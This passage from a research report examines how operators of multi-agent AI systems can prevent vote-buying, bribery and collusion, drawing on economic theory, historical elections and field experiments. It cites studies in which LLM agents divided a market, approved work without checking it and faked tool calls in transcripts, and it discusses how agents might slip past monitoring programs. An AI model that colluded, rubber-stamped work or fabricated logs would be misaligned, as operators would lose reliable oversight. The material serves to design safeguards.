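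This happened because richer applicants also tended to be better at the work. Weaver found that health services suffered when the richer applicants for a job were worse at it. Giving posts to political supporters may produce worse results than selling them to the highest bidder. *Patronage and Selection in Public Sector Organizations* (Colonnelli, Prem and Teso, 2020) found that political considerations led to the selection of less competent people.

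In the Hierarchical Game, selling the office would favour the agent that had contributed least, because an agent that keeps its tokens ends up richer than those that contribute.

An operator could still hold an open auction and collect the winning bid itself. If the post carries a premium of 16 tokens, identical candidates should bid close to 16, and the operator gets its premium back. The winner can't recover its bid by misbehaving, so it still has the salary to lose. The losers pay nothing. In theory, this solves the whole dilemma without a deposit that the operator later has to return.

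If the premium is too small, a corrupt agent can outbid an honest one for the office. Suppose the premium is 10 tokens, bribes of 4 are on offer and the operator catches one in five. The office is worth 10 to an honest agent and 11.2 to a corrupt one, so the corrupt agent wins the auction. Selling the office also gives the operator a motive to dismiss the winner on a pretext and sell it again, the same problem Dickens and colleagues describe with deposits.

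### Other ways to fill it

Each method removes some opportunities for side deals and has a cost of its own:

| Method | What it prevents or limits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Election | A bad manager can lose its post | Candidates can buy votes |
| Appointment by the operator | Vote-buying | The operator has to know who is good, and candidates court the operator |
| Merit test | Winning through popularity or favours | Effort goes into the test, and its grader becomes worth bribing |
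| Rotation | Campaigning | Bad managers get a turn too |
| Term limits | Long exchanges between a manager and its supporters | Good managers have to leave |
| Open auction | Wasteful spending by losers | The richest or most corrupt agent may win |
| Lot | Campaigning and vote-buying | The manager is only average, and extra copies get extra chances |

When a post is filled by rotation or by lot, no amount of effort can win it, so the operator can pay a large premium to keep the manager honest without causing agents to compete for the post.

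Whether it is worth choosing a manager by lot depends on how much the candidates differ. In the Hierarchical Game, Claude workers contributed much less under a Qwen manager than under a Grok manager. A group with four such workers would lose about 59 tokens a term on average by tossing a coin between the two instead of always choosing Grok. That is far more than the 12.8 tokens that five candidates would waste competing for a premium of 16. But if the candidates are five copies of one model, a draw loses very little.

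Rotation allows another kind of deal. If A manages this round and B the next, A can overlook B's free-riding and expect the same in return. Drawing the next manager's name only when the round begins makes this harder, since A doesn't know whom to please. A true lottery makes it harder still, because some agents may never get a turn in which to repay the favour.

Term limits make a manager's promises worthless in its final election, as happens in any election known to be the last. But a manager that can't stand again also has less reason to impress voters with good work. The councillors Ferraz and Finan studied seem to have worked harder because they could stand again. A retiring manager may also hand the post to an ally that continues the same arrangement. With AI agents, that ally could be a copy of the manager with the same memory, so term limits have to cover copies too.

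Appointment suits an operator that has a good record of each agent's past work. In the simulated fishing village, groups with a permanent prosocial leader did better than groups that elected one. If the record is poor, a test that resembles the job can supply the missing information, and a limit on attempts keeps candidates from putting too many resources into it. The operator could also use the test to make a shortlist and then pick from it at random. The shortlist keeps out the worst candidates, and the random pick means that no favour can guarantee anyone the post.

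### How Venice chose its doge

Venice's Great Council mixed votes and lots in this way to elect the doge, the head of state, from 1268 until the republic fell in 1797. Each election took ten rounds. Mowbray and Gollmann (2007), in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, analyse the procedure as a possible model for computers that have to elect a leader but can't trust one another.

| Round | Who took part | What they did |
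|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Great Council, about 480 men in 1268 | Drew 30 members by lot |
| 2 | The 30 | Drew 9 of themselves by lot |
| 3 | The 9 | Elected 40, each with at least 7 approvals |
| 4 | The 40 | Drew 12 of themselves by lot |
| 5 | The 12 | Elected 25, each with at least 9 approvals |
| 6 | The 25 | Drew 9 of themselves by lot |
| 7 | The 9 | Elected 45, each with at least 7 approvals |
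| 8 | The 45 | Drew 11 of themselves by lot |
| 9 | The 11 | Elected 41, each with at least 9 approvals |
| 10 | The 41 | Elected the doge with at least 25 approvals |

No two members of the same family could sit in the same group. Because of the draws, nobody could know in advance who the final 41 would be, so a briber had to pay many people who would end up with no say. The votes gave popular candidates a better chance than a pure lottery would have.

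Mowbray and Gollmann work out how many voters a briber would have to corrupt if a large council had only two factions. Their formula gives these chances of victory:

| Share of voters the candidate controls | Simple majority | Venice |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 7% |
| 30% | 0% | 19% |
| 40% | 0% | 33% |
| 51% | 100% | 52% |
| 77% | 100% | 90% |

Venice's method was therefore better against a briber who could reach most of the voters and worse against one who could reach only a few. With AI agents, the briber who can reach most voters is the bigger worry, because a message that persuades one copy of a model will probably persuade the others.

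A group of five agents is too small for ten rounds, but it can still use a random draw. After the campaign, the operator draws three of the five voters at random, and only those three vote. A candidate that controls three of the five votes, including its own, then wins 70 percent of the time, rather than always as in an ordinary majority vote. The draw also gives a candidate that controls only two votes a 30 percent chance of winning, when it would otherwise lose.

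Venice's procedure for electing a doge can be simplified without losing its effect. Mowbray and Gollmann describe a seven-round version with nearly identical chances, and suspect that the full ceremony was partly theatre that showed the council took the choice seriously. The weak point was the draw. After 1328, the lots were drawn by the first boy a certain official saw on leaving St Mark's Basilica, so a faction could have trained a boy and sent him to the right spot. An operator has the same problem if one agent supplies the random numbers, and can avoid it by combining numbers from several sources.

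It is hard to say how much the lots contributed to Venice's stability. Molinari (2020), in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*, thinks the procedure was meant to stop a family from installing its own candidate and taking permanent control, but notes that the city also secluded the voters. The office was also not very lucrative. The doge paid state expenses with his own money, and strict laws kept him from profiting from his role, so there was less rent to compete for. Even so, the 75 doges chosen this way had only 44 surnames among them. Genoa also combined lots with votes in an elaborate system from 1528. Molinari simulated that system in *Much ado about nothing* and found it heavily biased.

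### When challengers split the vote

Under plurality rule, an incumbent A with only one supporter, B, can win if C, D and E each vote for themselves. A runoff adds a second vote between A and one of the three challengers. If the challenger is C, and D and E both prefer C to A, then C wins by three votes to two. A now needs a second supporter, so winning the office costs it more. But D and E can no longer win, which makes their votes easier to buy. The operator can reduce this risk by holding the second vote immediately after the first and allowing no private messages in between.

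Under approval voting, if C, D and E each approve of all three challengers, every challenger gets three votes and beats A, which has two. The operator then breaks the tie at random.

A salary can spoil this by tempting each challenger to approve only of itself. If C does so while D and E approve of all three challengers, C gets three votes, D and E get two each, and C wins outright. If all three approve only of themselves, A wins again. Agents without a stake in the salary may instead approve of too many candidates, as those in the AI Village apparently did.

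A runoff can also eliminate the best compromise. Mowbray and Gollmann give an example with 480 voters, of whom 200 support candidate X, 180 support Y and 100 support Z. X's supporters like Y least, and everyone else likes X least. X wins under plurality rule, although 280 voters would prefer either of the others. In a runoff, Z is eliminated and Y beats X by 280 to 200. Z would win head-to-head against either of them, beating X by 280 to 200 and Y by 300 to 180. Under approval voting, Z would win with 480 approvals if every voter approved of their two favourites.

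For a small group with a paid manager, the runoff looks safer because it doesn't depend on candidates supporting their rivals while they themselves can still win. A ban on voting for oneself, as in the fishing village, would help under any of these rules. None of the experiments has compared the rules with a salary at stake.

### A vote that nobody can prove

The counting rule changes how many votes a candidate has to buy, and secrecy affects whether buying votes works at all. In Stokes's model, a buyer that can never catch voters who break the deal has no reason to offer them anything.

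Hiding the votes doesn't prevent vote selling if voters can prove how they voted. Tuinstra and Benaloh (1994), in *Receipt-Free Secret-Ballot Elections*, pointed out that all earlier electronic voting systems with verifiable results let voters take away a receipt that could convince a buyer. A voting booth avoids this problem because a voter can claim anything after leaving it. Cryptographers call a system *receipt-free* if voters can't prove how they voted even when they want to. This is hard to achieve, and others later showed that one of Tuinstra and Benaloh's own schemes was not receipt-free.

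An operator that runs all the agents can come close without any cryptography by collecting each vote through a private channel, counting the votes itself and announcing only the winner. An agent can still tell A how it voted, but it could send the same message after voting for someone else. The protection disappears if agents can read one another's logs, because the log then serves as a receipt. Letting agents change their vote until the deadline helps, since a record of one vote doesn't prove it was the last.

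In very small groups, announcing only the winner can still reveal that a voter broke a deal. A candidate can also promise several agents rewards if it wins, without checking how they voted. But each agent would get the reward whether or not it voted for the candidate, so the promise gives it a reason to support the candidate only if its own vote might decide the result.

### Keeping votes secret on a public record

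Some groups of agents may have no single operator that everyone trusts to count votes. Public blockchains, which are shared records that no one party controls, already have this problem. By default, anyone can read the votes on them, so someone who buys votes can easily check that the sellers voted as agreed. Charbonnet's *A Technical Introduction to MACI 1.0* gives the typical offer as "join our pool (vote our way)" in return for a share of the rewards.

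MACI (Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure) is voting software for the Ethereum blockchain that tries to prevent collusion. Vitalik Buterin outlined the method in *Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure*. Each voter registers a key, which is a secret number used to sign messages, and posts encrypted messages that only a coordinator can read. A message contains either a vote or a new key that replaces the old one. The coordinator goes through the messages in order, ignores any vote signed with an old key, and publishes the result with a mathematical proof that it counted correctly. The proof reveals nothing about individual votes.

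A voter can show a buyer its encrypted vote and prove what the message contains, but it can't prove that it hadn't already changed its key. If it had, the vote doesn't count, so the buyer can't be sure of getting the vote it is paying for.

Voters have to trust the coordinator to keep their votes secret. PSE's *Welcome to MACI*, the documentation by the team that maintains the software, explains that a dishonest coordinator can't block votes or falsify the count. But the coordinator can read every vote, and PSE acknowledges that a coordinator could work with the bribers. If the coordinator were an AI agent, it would be another officeholder worth bribing.

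MACI also relies on somebody else to ensure that each legitimate voter has exactly one key. Otherwise one party could register many voters and "collude with themselves", in the words of the discussion of Buterin's proposal. That would be a serious gap among AI agents, which are easy to copy. MACI also doesn't stop a voter from handing over control of its key through tamper-proof hardware that prevents either side from cheating. Another weakness, found by a commenter on the proposal, is that whoever posts the first vote can show that no key change came before it. The suggested remedy was for everyone's software to change keys automatically at the start.

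### Networks that elect and pay their own officials

Two blockchain networks have used votes to decide who receives newly issued money. People and firms ran the software in both, so the bargaining was between humans using computers rather than between AI agents.

On the EOS blockchain, launched in 2018, coin holders elect 21 *block producers*, which maintain the shared record and receive new coins for doing so. In September 2018, a leaked spreadsheet attributed to the cryptocurrency exchange Huobi appeared to show that Huobi had traded votes with other producers and received a share of some producers' earnings. Huobi denied having any such financial agreement, and Block.one, which developed the EOS software, called the claims unverified.

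Whether or not the allegations were true, the rules made such trades easy. Votes were public, so each side could check that the other had voted as agreed. Each account could also vote for up to 30 candidates, so a producer could vote for a partner and still vote for itself. Approval voting stops challengers from splitting the vote, but it makes votes similarly easy to trade when voters are also candidates.

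Bittensor, a network that pays for machine-learning work in its own currency, consists of many separate projects called *subnets*. Until February 2025, its largest *validators*, which check and score the work, voted on how to divide new coins among the subnets. A validator with a stake in a subnet could vote rewards to it at little expense to itself. The network then replaced the vote by giving each subnet its own token and using the tokens' market prices to set the shares.

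Under the new system, someone who wants to direct more rewards to a subnet has to buy its token and loses money if the price falls. A rich enough supporter can still afford to favour a subnet this way. An operator could copy this system by making agents stake some of their own tokens on a candidate for manager and returning the stake only if the group does well. The richest agents would then have the most say, as in an auction.

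## How can an operator keep an office-holder from being bought?

Choosing a reviewer by lot stops agents from buying the post but not from bribing whoever gets it. To prevent bribery, an operator can make honest reports pay better than bribes, have someone independent check the reports, or give each party to a deal a reason to betray the other. Independent checks have the best evidence, which comes from field experiments on people. In experiments where a written rule alone did little, AI agents responded to enforced fines and to rewards for evidence, but none of those experiments involved a bribe.

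### The price of an honest report

The economist Jean Tirole set out the standard model of this problem in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985). The model has an operator, a worker and a supervisor who learns things about the work that the operator can't see. In one example, an engineer inspects a sample of a worker's output and may report fewer faulty pieces than the sample contained.

If the operator could see every payment, a fixed wage would be enough to keep a supervisor honest, because the supervisor would gain nothing by lying. But a fixed wage doesn't reward honesty either, so a tiny secret bribe is enough to change the report. Rewarding honest reports doesn't help in Tirole's most extreme case, where the worker and the supervisor agree before the work begins to share whatever the operator pays them. The worker then gets back part of any reward the supervisor earns for exposing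 the worker's faults.

An operator can do better if the two bargain only after the supervisor has found a fault. Suppose the worker gains 10 tokens if the fault stays hidden, and a bribe loses 30 percent of its value on the way, perhaps because the worker's favours are worth less to the supervisor than they cost the worker. The supervisor can then receive at most 7 tokens. If $G$ is the worker's gain and $k$ is the share of a bribe that arrives, the reward $R$ for reporting the fault has to satisfy

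$$R \ge kG = 0.7 \times 10 = 7.$$

The operator can also reduce the reward needed to keep the office-holder honest by reducing how much the worker gains from hiding a fault. If the worker gains only 5 tokens, a reward of 3.5 tokens is enough. Tirole concludes that the threat of collusion limits how strongly an organisation can reward or punish its workers.

Making favours harder to deliver has a similar effect. In the Hierarchical Game, only the manager has reward tokens, which triple in value when they are transferred. If a worker had these tokens, it could turn its gain of 10 into a bribe worth 30, and the operator would have to pay 30 for an honest report.

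A reward for finding faults can also tempt a supervisor to invent them, or to demand money for not inventing them. The operator should therefore pay only for faults it can confirm, such as code that fails a test. Faults are much harder to confirm in an essay or a plan.

A worker might also pay the supervisor not to inspect its work. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) finds that the operator can ignore this risk if inspection costs little and is likely to find something. Otherwise the supervisor may skip inspections even without a bribe. If one assignment in ten is faulty, a reward of 7 tokens for finding a fault is worth an average of only 0.7 tokens per inspection, so a reviewer that has to spend 1 token to read the work does better by not reading it.

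It is a separate question whether AI agents respond to incentives as the theory assumes. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that it is rational for an imperfectly monitored agent to hide information if it has a conflicting goal, has private information and knows it is being monitored. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) studied procedures that pair up participants, as school admissions do. It found that these procedures, designed for self-interested participants, worked more as intended with language models than with people. This is weak evidence about bribery, but it is a reason to take the calculations seriously.

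### When is it cheaper to tolerate the bribe?

If a fault costs the operator only 5 tokens, the operator should tolerate it rather than pay 7 to hear about it. It could also do without a supervisor and save the salary. But the operator also has to count losses from later faults, because a worker that can always hide its faults has less reason to avoid them.

Keeping the supervisor honest may also cost the operator less than 7 tokens. If the supervisor finds a fault in one assignment out of ten, it can expect 0.7 tokens in rewards per assignment, and the operator may be able to lower the supervisor's fixed wage by that amount. A person who dislikes uncertain income would want extra pay for accepting this, but it isn't clear that a language model would.

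Another way to save money is to add a second, independent supervisor. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée, 1993) analyses this using an internal auditor who may collude with the manager and a more expensive external auditor who does not.

Suppose an honest outsider rechecks a share $p$ of the reports that found no fault, and always discovers a hidden one. The worker then loses its gain and the supervisor pays a fine of 8 tokens. Hiding the fault is now worth only $10(1-p)$ to the worker, so the supervisor can receive at most $7(1-p)$ and risks losing $8p$ on average. The necessary reward falls to

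$$R \ge 7(1-p) - 8p = 7 - 15p.$$

If the outsider rechecks 20 percent of these reports, the reward has to be 4 tokens. At 47 percent, the operator doesn't need to pay a reward. With a fine of 43 tokens, rechecking 14 percent would be enough to make the reward unnecessary.

The operator also has to pay for the checks, and most of them are of honest reports. If one assignment in ten is faulty, an operator who rechecks 47 percent of the other nine makes about 4.2 checks to save one reward of 7 tokens. This is worthwhile only if a check costs less than about 1.7 tokens. With the larger fine, the operator could pay up to 5.6 tokens per check.

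A second supervisor can help even if the worker can bribe both. Suppose both inspect the same work and the operator rewards only the first to report a fault. The worker has to offer each of them as much as the reward, but it can deliver only 7 tokens in total. Any reward above 3.5 tokens is therefore enough to outbid the worker, half of what would be needed with a single supervisor. This works only if the supervisors decide separately, which they hardly do if they share a memory. Two copies of one model may well accept the same bad excuse.

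Someone still has to check the last checker. In *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026), the operator starts with the agent whose work is easiest to check, relies on that agent to monitor the next, and so on. This favours familiar, easily monitored tasks, though confidential random assignment can reduce that bias. The model leaves out collusion, but the paper suggests that if side payments were possible, agents higher up would need incentives that outweigh the largest bribe from below.

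### A certain audit on Indonesian roads

A higher chance of an audit reduced theft in an experiment on village road projects. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that had received money to surface a dirt road. Officials in 283 randomly chosen villages learned before construction began that the government would definitely audit the project. In the other villages, the chance of an audit stayed at about 4 percent.

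Engineers dug samples out of each road, and surveyors collected local prices and wages, to estimate what the road had actually cost. The team also built four short test roads to find out how much material normally disappears during construction. Olken then compared each estimate with what the village claimed to have spent.

The missing share of spending on roads was 27.7 percent in villages that were not promised an audit and 19.2 percent in villages that were. That difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. On a broader measure that includes structures such as culverts, the missing share was 9.1 percentage points lower in the villages promised an audit, which is statistically significant. According to Olken, the audits saved more than enough to justify their cost.

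Almost a fifth of the money still disappeared when an audit was certain, mainly because audits rarely led to punishment. The auditors found problems in 90 percent of the villages, but most were poor paperwork, such as missing receipts, which doesn't prove theft. They read their findings aloud at a village meeting, and the audits had their largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years, reducing the missing share to an estimated 6 percent. An operator that audits every decision of a manager agent but never acts on the findings should also expect only a modest result.

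Officials also gave more project jobs to their relatives when they expected an audit. The auditors didn't check who had been hired, so Olken suggests that one form of corruption partly replaced another. A manager agent could similarly respond to an audit of its reward tokens by giving its supporters easier assignments.

Monitoring by villagers worked less well. Olken's team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and attendance rose by about 40 percent. Less of the wage money went missing, but the invitations had no effect on losses from materials, which made up most of the spending. Villagers had a personal interest in their own wages but could leave it to others to check the materials. Worker agents might likewise complain about rewards that a manager owes them but overlook damage that falls only on the operator.

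Some villagers also received anonymous comment forms. The forms reduced the missing spending only where schools distributed them, not where local leaders could give them to their supporters. An operator that wants workers' opinions of a manager shouldn't collect them through the manager.

### Auditors who no longer needed the client

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that 29 percent of audit readings under this system falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements.

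The state already had rules against this. An audit firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its licence for false reports. Even with these rules, a lenient auditor got more business.

Duflo and colleagues assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system for two years. The system assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning the auditor. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

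Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The factories also reduced their pollution, especially the dirtiest ones.

The experiment tested the whole package, so it can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. A generous fee without checks leaves room for side payments, and checks do little if a lenient auditor can still expect the client to hire it again. They also found some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own, though this evidence didn't come from random assignment.

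A manager agent that can choose its own reviewer is in the same position as the Gujarat factories that chose their own auditors. It can try several reviewers and keep the most lenient one without ever offering a bribe. Preventing this is easier than it was in Gujarat, because the operator only has to assign the reviewer at random.

### A reviewer that is right without looking

Paying reviewers for accuracy can fail when most of the work is good. *PROVE* studied a task much like Cahyono's, in which two agents were supposed to approve each other's work only after receiving its complete record. The work was correct 87 percent of the time, so a reviewer that approved everything was right just as often.

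An operator could add a penalty for approving bad work, but the penalty has to grow as workers improve. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one costs 1, with an extra penalty $\lambda$ for approving faulty work. If a share $p$ of the work is correct, a reviewer that hasn't seen any evidence does better by approving unless

$$\lambda \ge \frac{4p-2}{1-p}.$$

At 87 percent the penalty has to be about 11 points, and at 95 percent it has to be 36.

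*PROVE* therefore trained a Qwen model with rewards that depended on evidence. A correct verdict based on the complete record scored 1 point, and a wrong one lost 1. Approving without the record also lost 1 point, even if the work was good, while rejecting without it scored 0. On new tasks, the share of episodes in which both agents approved without the record fell from 65 percent to 1 percent. The agents' own work did not get measurably worse.

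The training also helped when only one of the two agents had received it. The trained agent approved without the record in 8.5 percent of its verdicts, compared with 72.5 percent when both agents were untrained. Trained reviewers rejected 70 percent of faulty work, up from 25 percent.

These agents never received a bribe, and a program could check whether the record had arrived. The method is better suited to code that has to pass tests than to a judgement about who would make a good manager. It also requires control over a model's training, which a company that rents its models may not have.

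Accuracy pay probably worked better in Gujarat because the auditors had to report measurements. An auditor who hasn't visited a factory can guess that it is within the limit, but is unlikely to guess the reading an engineer will get ten days later. An operator could ask its reviewers for a yes or no along with something similarly hard to guess, such as the output of a particular test.

### Rewarding the first to confess

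An operator can offer immunity to the first participant that reports a deal, rather than try to find the deal from outside. Competition authorities call this *leniency*. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives the example of the manufacturer MAN, which revealed a European truck cartel and avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros.

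*Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust*, a 2012 article by Maria Bigoni and colleagues, compared ordinary fines, leniency and rewards for reporting in laboratory markets with human players. Leniency deterred people from forming cartels, but the cartels that still formed were more stable. Prices fell to the competitive level when a person who reported a cartel also received a reward.

In the earlier five-agent example, A buys B's vote with rewards worth 15 tokens a term. To make B report the deal immediately, the operator would have to pay more than 15. But B could collect most of the tokens first and report A at the end of the term, so a smaller reward for reporting might deter A from offering the deal.

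However, the reward for reporting a deal must not exceed the buyer's fine. If the operator pays 16 tokens for a report and fines the buyer 10, two agents can stage a deal, report it and share a profit of 6. Idowu and colleagues warn of a similar abuse, in which agents take turns colluding and reporting. They also point out that agents may file false reports against rivals, or exclude agents that reported them from later deals. An agent that learned to collude in training may not recognise collusion as something to report.

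No study has tested leniency on agents that trade votes for favours. In Cahyono's study, some agents admitted, at their partner's expense, that they had not received a complete record, and they did so without any offer of immunity. An operator may want to try simply asking agents about their deals before setting up a system of rewards.

Some reformers want to punish only the person who takes the bribe. In 2011 Kaushik Basu, then chief economic adviser to the Indian government, proposed this for bribes that officials demand for something people are already entitled to. The payer would get the money back and could report the official without fear of prosecution. Klaus Abbink and colleagues tested the idea in a laboratory experiment, *Letting the Briber Go Free* (2014). Officials demanded fewer bribes, but the effect was weaker when they could retaliate or the payer had little to gain by reporting.

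The rule fits a reviewer that demands a favour before approving good work. It would backfire when a worker offers a bribe to get bad work approved, because the worker would risk nothing by trying. In vote-buying, the voter takes the bribe, but the candidate usually organises the deals and has more to gain. An operator would do better to punish the candidate and give immunity to voters that report the bribe.

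### A written ban and an enforced fine

Agents that earn money by colluding may ignore a rule that merely forbids it. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested this in a simulated market where two agents each ran a firm and decided every round how much of two products to make. The agents could not talk to each other, but they could still collude by dividing the market, with each firm concentrating on a different product.

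One version had no rule, and another had a written ban on collusion in the prompt. In a third, a program checked the firms' published quantities for signs of market division and responded with a warning, then fines, and finally suspension. The fines rose from 35 to 100 percent of a round's profit. Firms that returned to competition could earn credits that reduced their penalties.

Each version ran 90 times. The researchers rated collusion from 0 to 4 according to how far the market was divided:

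| | No rule | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion (rating 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Penalties reduced the average rating in all six combinations of models. The written ban lowered the rating from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of Grok-4 Fast agents but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the program punished much the same patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion. An agent could have lowered its rating by making a little more of the second product without really competing. Profits fell by 16 percent compared with no rule, which suggests that competition increased, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attribute the fall partly to the fines. They had also adjusted the penalties in earlier trials, but they used one fixed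 text for the ban, and a better text might have done more. Agents in Zeng and Rudzicz's experiments refused most secret advantages when the offer itself raised ethical concerns, so a warning that accompanies the offer may be more effective than a general rule.

The penalties also had to be frequent. The program issued 427 fines, and at least one firm received a warning or penalty in 81 of the 90 runs. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues write that penalties deter collusion when $pS \ge \Delta\pi$, where $p$ is the chance that collusion leads to a penalty, $S$ is the size of the penalty and $\Delta\pi$ is the gain from colluding. Cahyono's 10-point penalty was too small to meet this condition.

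In a market, as in an office, agents meet repeatedly and gain by coordinating at someone else's expense. But the firms in this market made no side payments and had no authority over each other, and everything they did to collude was visible in their published quantities. A manager that approves bad work in return for a vote may leave no such trace. The closest equivalent for an office would be a program that compares each worker's rewards with its contributions and flags a manager that gives larger rewards to workers who voted for it than to others who did the same work. It would miss favours such as easy assignments unless the operator also measured how hard each assignment was.

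### Reviews, free purchases and visible names

Less obvious rules can also affect agents' behaviour. *House Rules*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, describes a simulated economy in which agents play poker, sell one another code and talk in a public chat. When buyers could no longer post public reviews, the number of purchases made in three hours fell from 12.2 to 2.5. When purchases cost the buyer nothing but the seller still got paid, the number rose from 12.2 to 32.0.

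More purchases aren't necessarily good or bad. But the result for free purchases matters for how an office is funded, because a manager that rewards workers from the operator's budget is also spending someone else's money. In the Hierarchical Game, managers paid for rewards themselves, which restrained their spending. An operator that funds the rewards loses that restraint and will need to check more closely who receives the money.

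Public reviews seem to help agents trade with strangers. If the reviews cover how well a manager keeps its promises, they could help vote-buyers in the same way.

Scoring agents by rank, which makes one agent's gain another's loss, also changed the results. A pattern the paper calls "extreme laddering" appeared in 19 of 291 cases, about 25 times as often as expected by chance. Showing each agent's model family had a much smaller effect. It led to one message proposing that agents of the same model coordinate, which no agent answered.

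### Setting up the checks

The table shows which of an operator's choices researchers have tested and which rest on argument. "Tested on agents" means that researchers changed this rule or something close to it in an experiment, usually in a setting without an office.

| Decision | Choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the reviewer? | The operator, at random for each job | Tested on people, as part of a package (Duflo and colleagues) |
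| When does the worker learn who it is? | After handing in the work | Argued from theory |
| Who pays the reviewer? | The operator, with a fee that doesn't depend on the verdict | Tested on people, in the same package |
| Who checks the reviewer? | An independent checker repeats a random sample | Tested on people, in the same package |
| What counts as a valid approval? | One backed by evidence that a program can confirm | Tested on agents, through training (*PROVE*) |
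| What follows a violation? | Penalties that rise and that exceed the gain | Tested on agents, in a market (Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues) |
| Should agents know about audits? | Yes, before the work starts, but not which items | Tested on people (Olken; Duflo and colleagues) |
| What does the first agent to report a deal get? | Immunity, and a reward smaller than the fine | Tested on people, in cartels; the limit on the reward is theory |
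| What does the operator log? | Messages, rewards, assignments and what the reviewer opened | Argued from theory |
| What needs a human? | Appointing reviewers, changing pay rules, removing agents | Argued from theory |

A fixed fee leaves a reviewer open to small bribes, while a reward for reporting faults, as in Tirole's model, tempts it to invent them. The operator could address both problems by paying the reviewer when it agrees with an independent check, whether or not it reports faults, as in Gujarat's second year. Until the operator can afford such checks, a reward for confirmed faults is the better choice for code, and a fixed fee is probably safer for work that is a matter of taste.

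Idowu and colleagues recommend recording messages between agents, their actions and any changes to their memory. The log also needs to show which files a reviewer opened and for how long, so that the operator can detect one that agreed not to look. The agents must not be able to edit the record. *PROVE* points out that agents in the Hugging Face incident faked tool calls in their own transcripts. Agents also shouldn't be able to read one another's records, so that the ballot stays secret.

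A log doesn't prevent deals unless someone acts on it, and no person can read everything that hundreds of agents write. A program can flag suspicious cases, and random audits make it harder for agents to learn which patterns the program misses. Agents running on the same model often behave alike without having agreed on anything, so the operator should investigate a flagged case before imposing a fine.

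People should make decisions that are rare and hard to reverse. In *Institutional AI*, the program imposed 427 fines but only 12 suspensions, and refused 244 other requests for suspension because the coordination hadn't lasted long enough. A person could have reviewed all 12 suspensions but would have struggled to keep up with the fines. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* argues that penalties for agents should be proportionate and reversible, which also limits the damage when a program fines an innocent agent.

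If the agents belong to different firms, each firm has to pay its own agents' fines. Idowu and colleagues note that a developer can restart a penalised agent under a new name or with slight changes, which would easily clear its history. The firms would also have to agree on who appoints the reviewer, since a firm that chose its own would have the same advantage as the factories in Gujarat.
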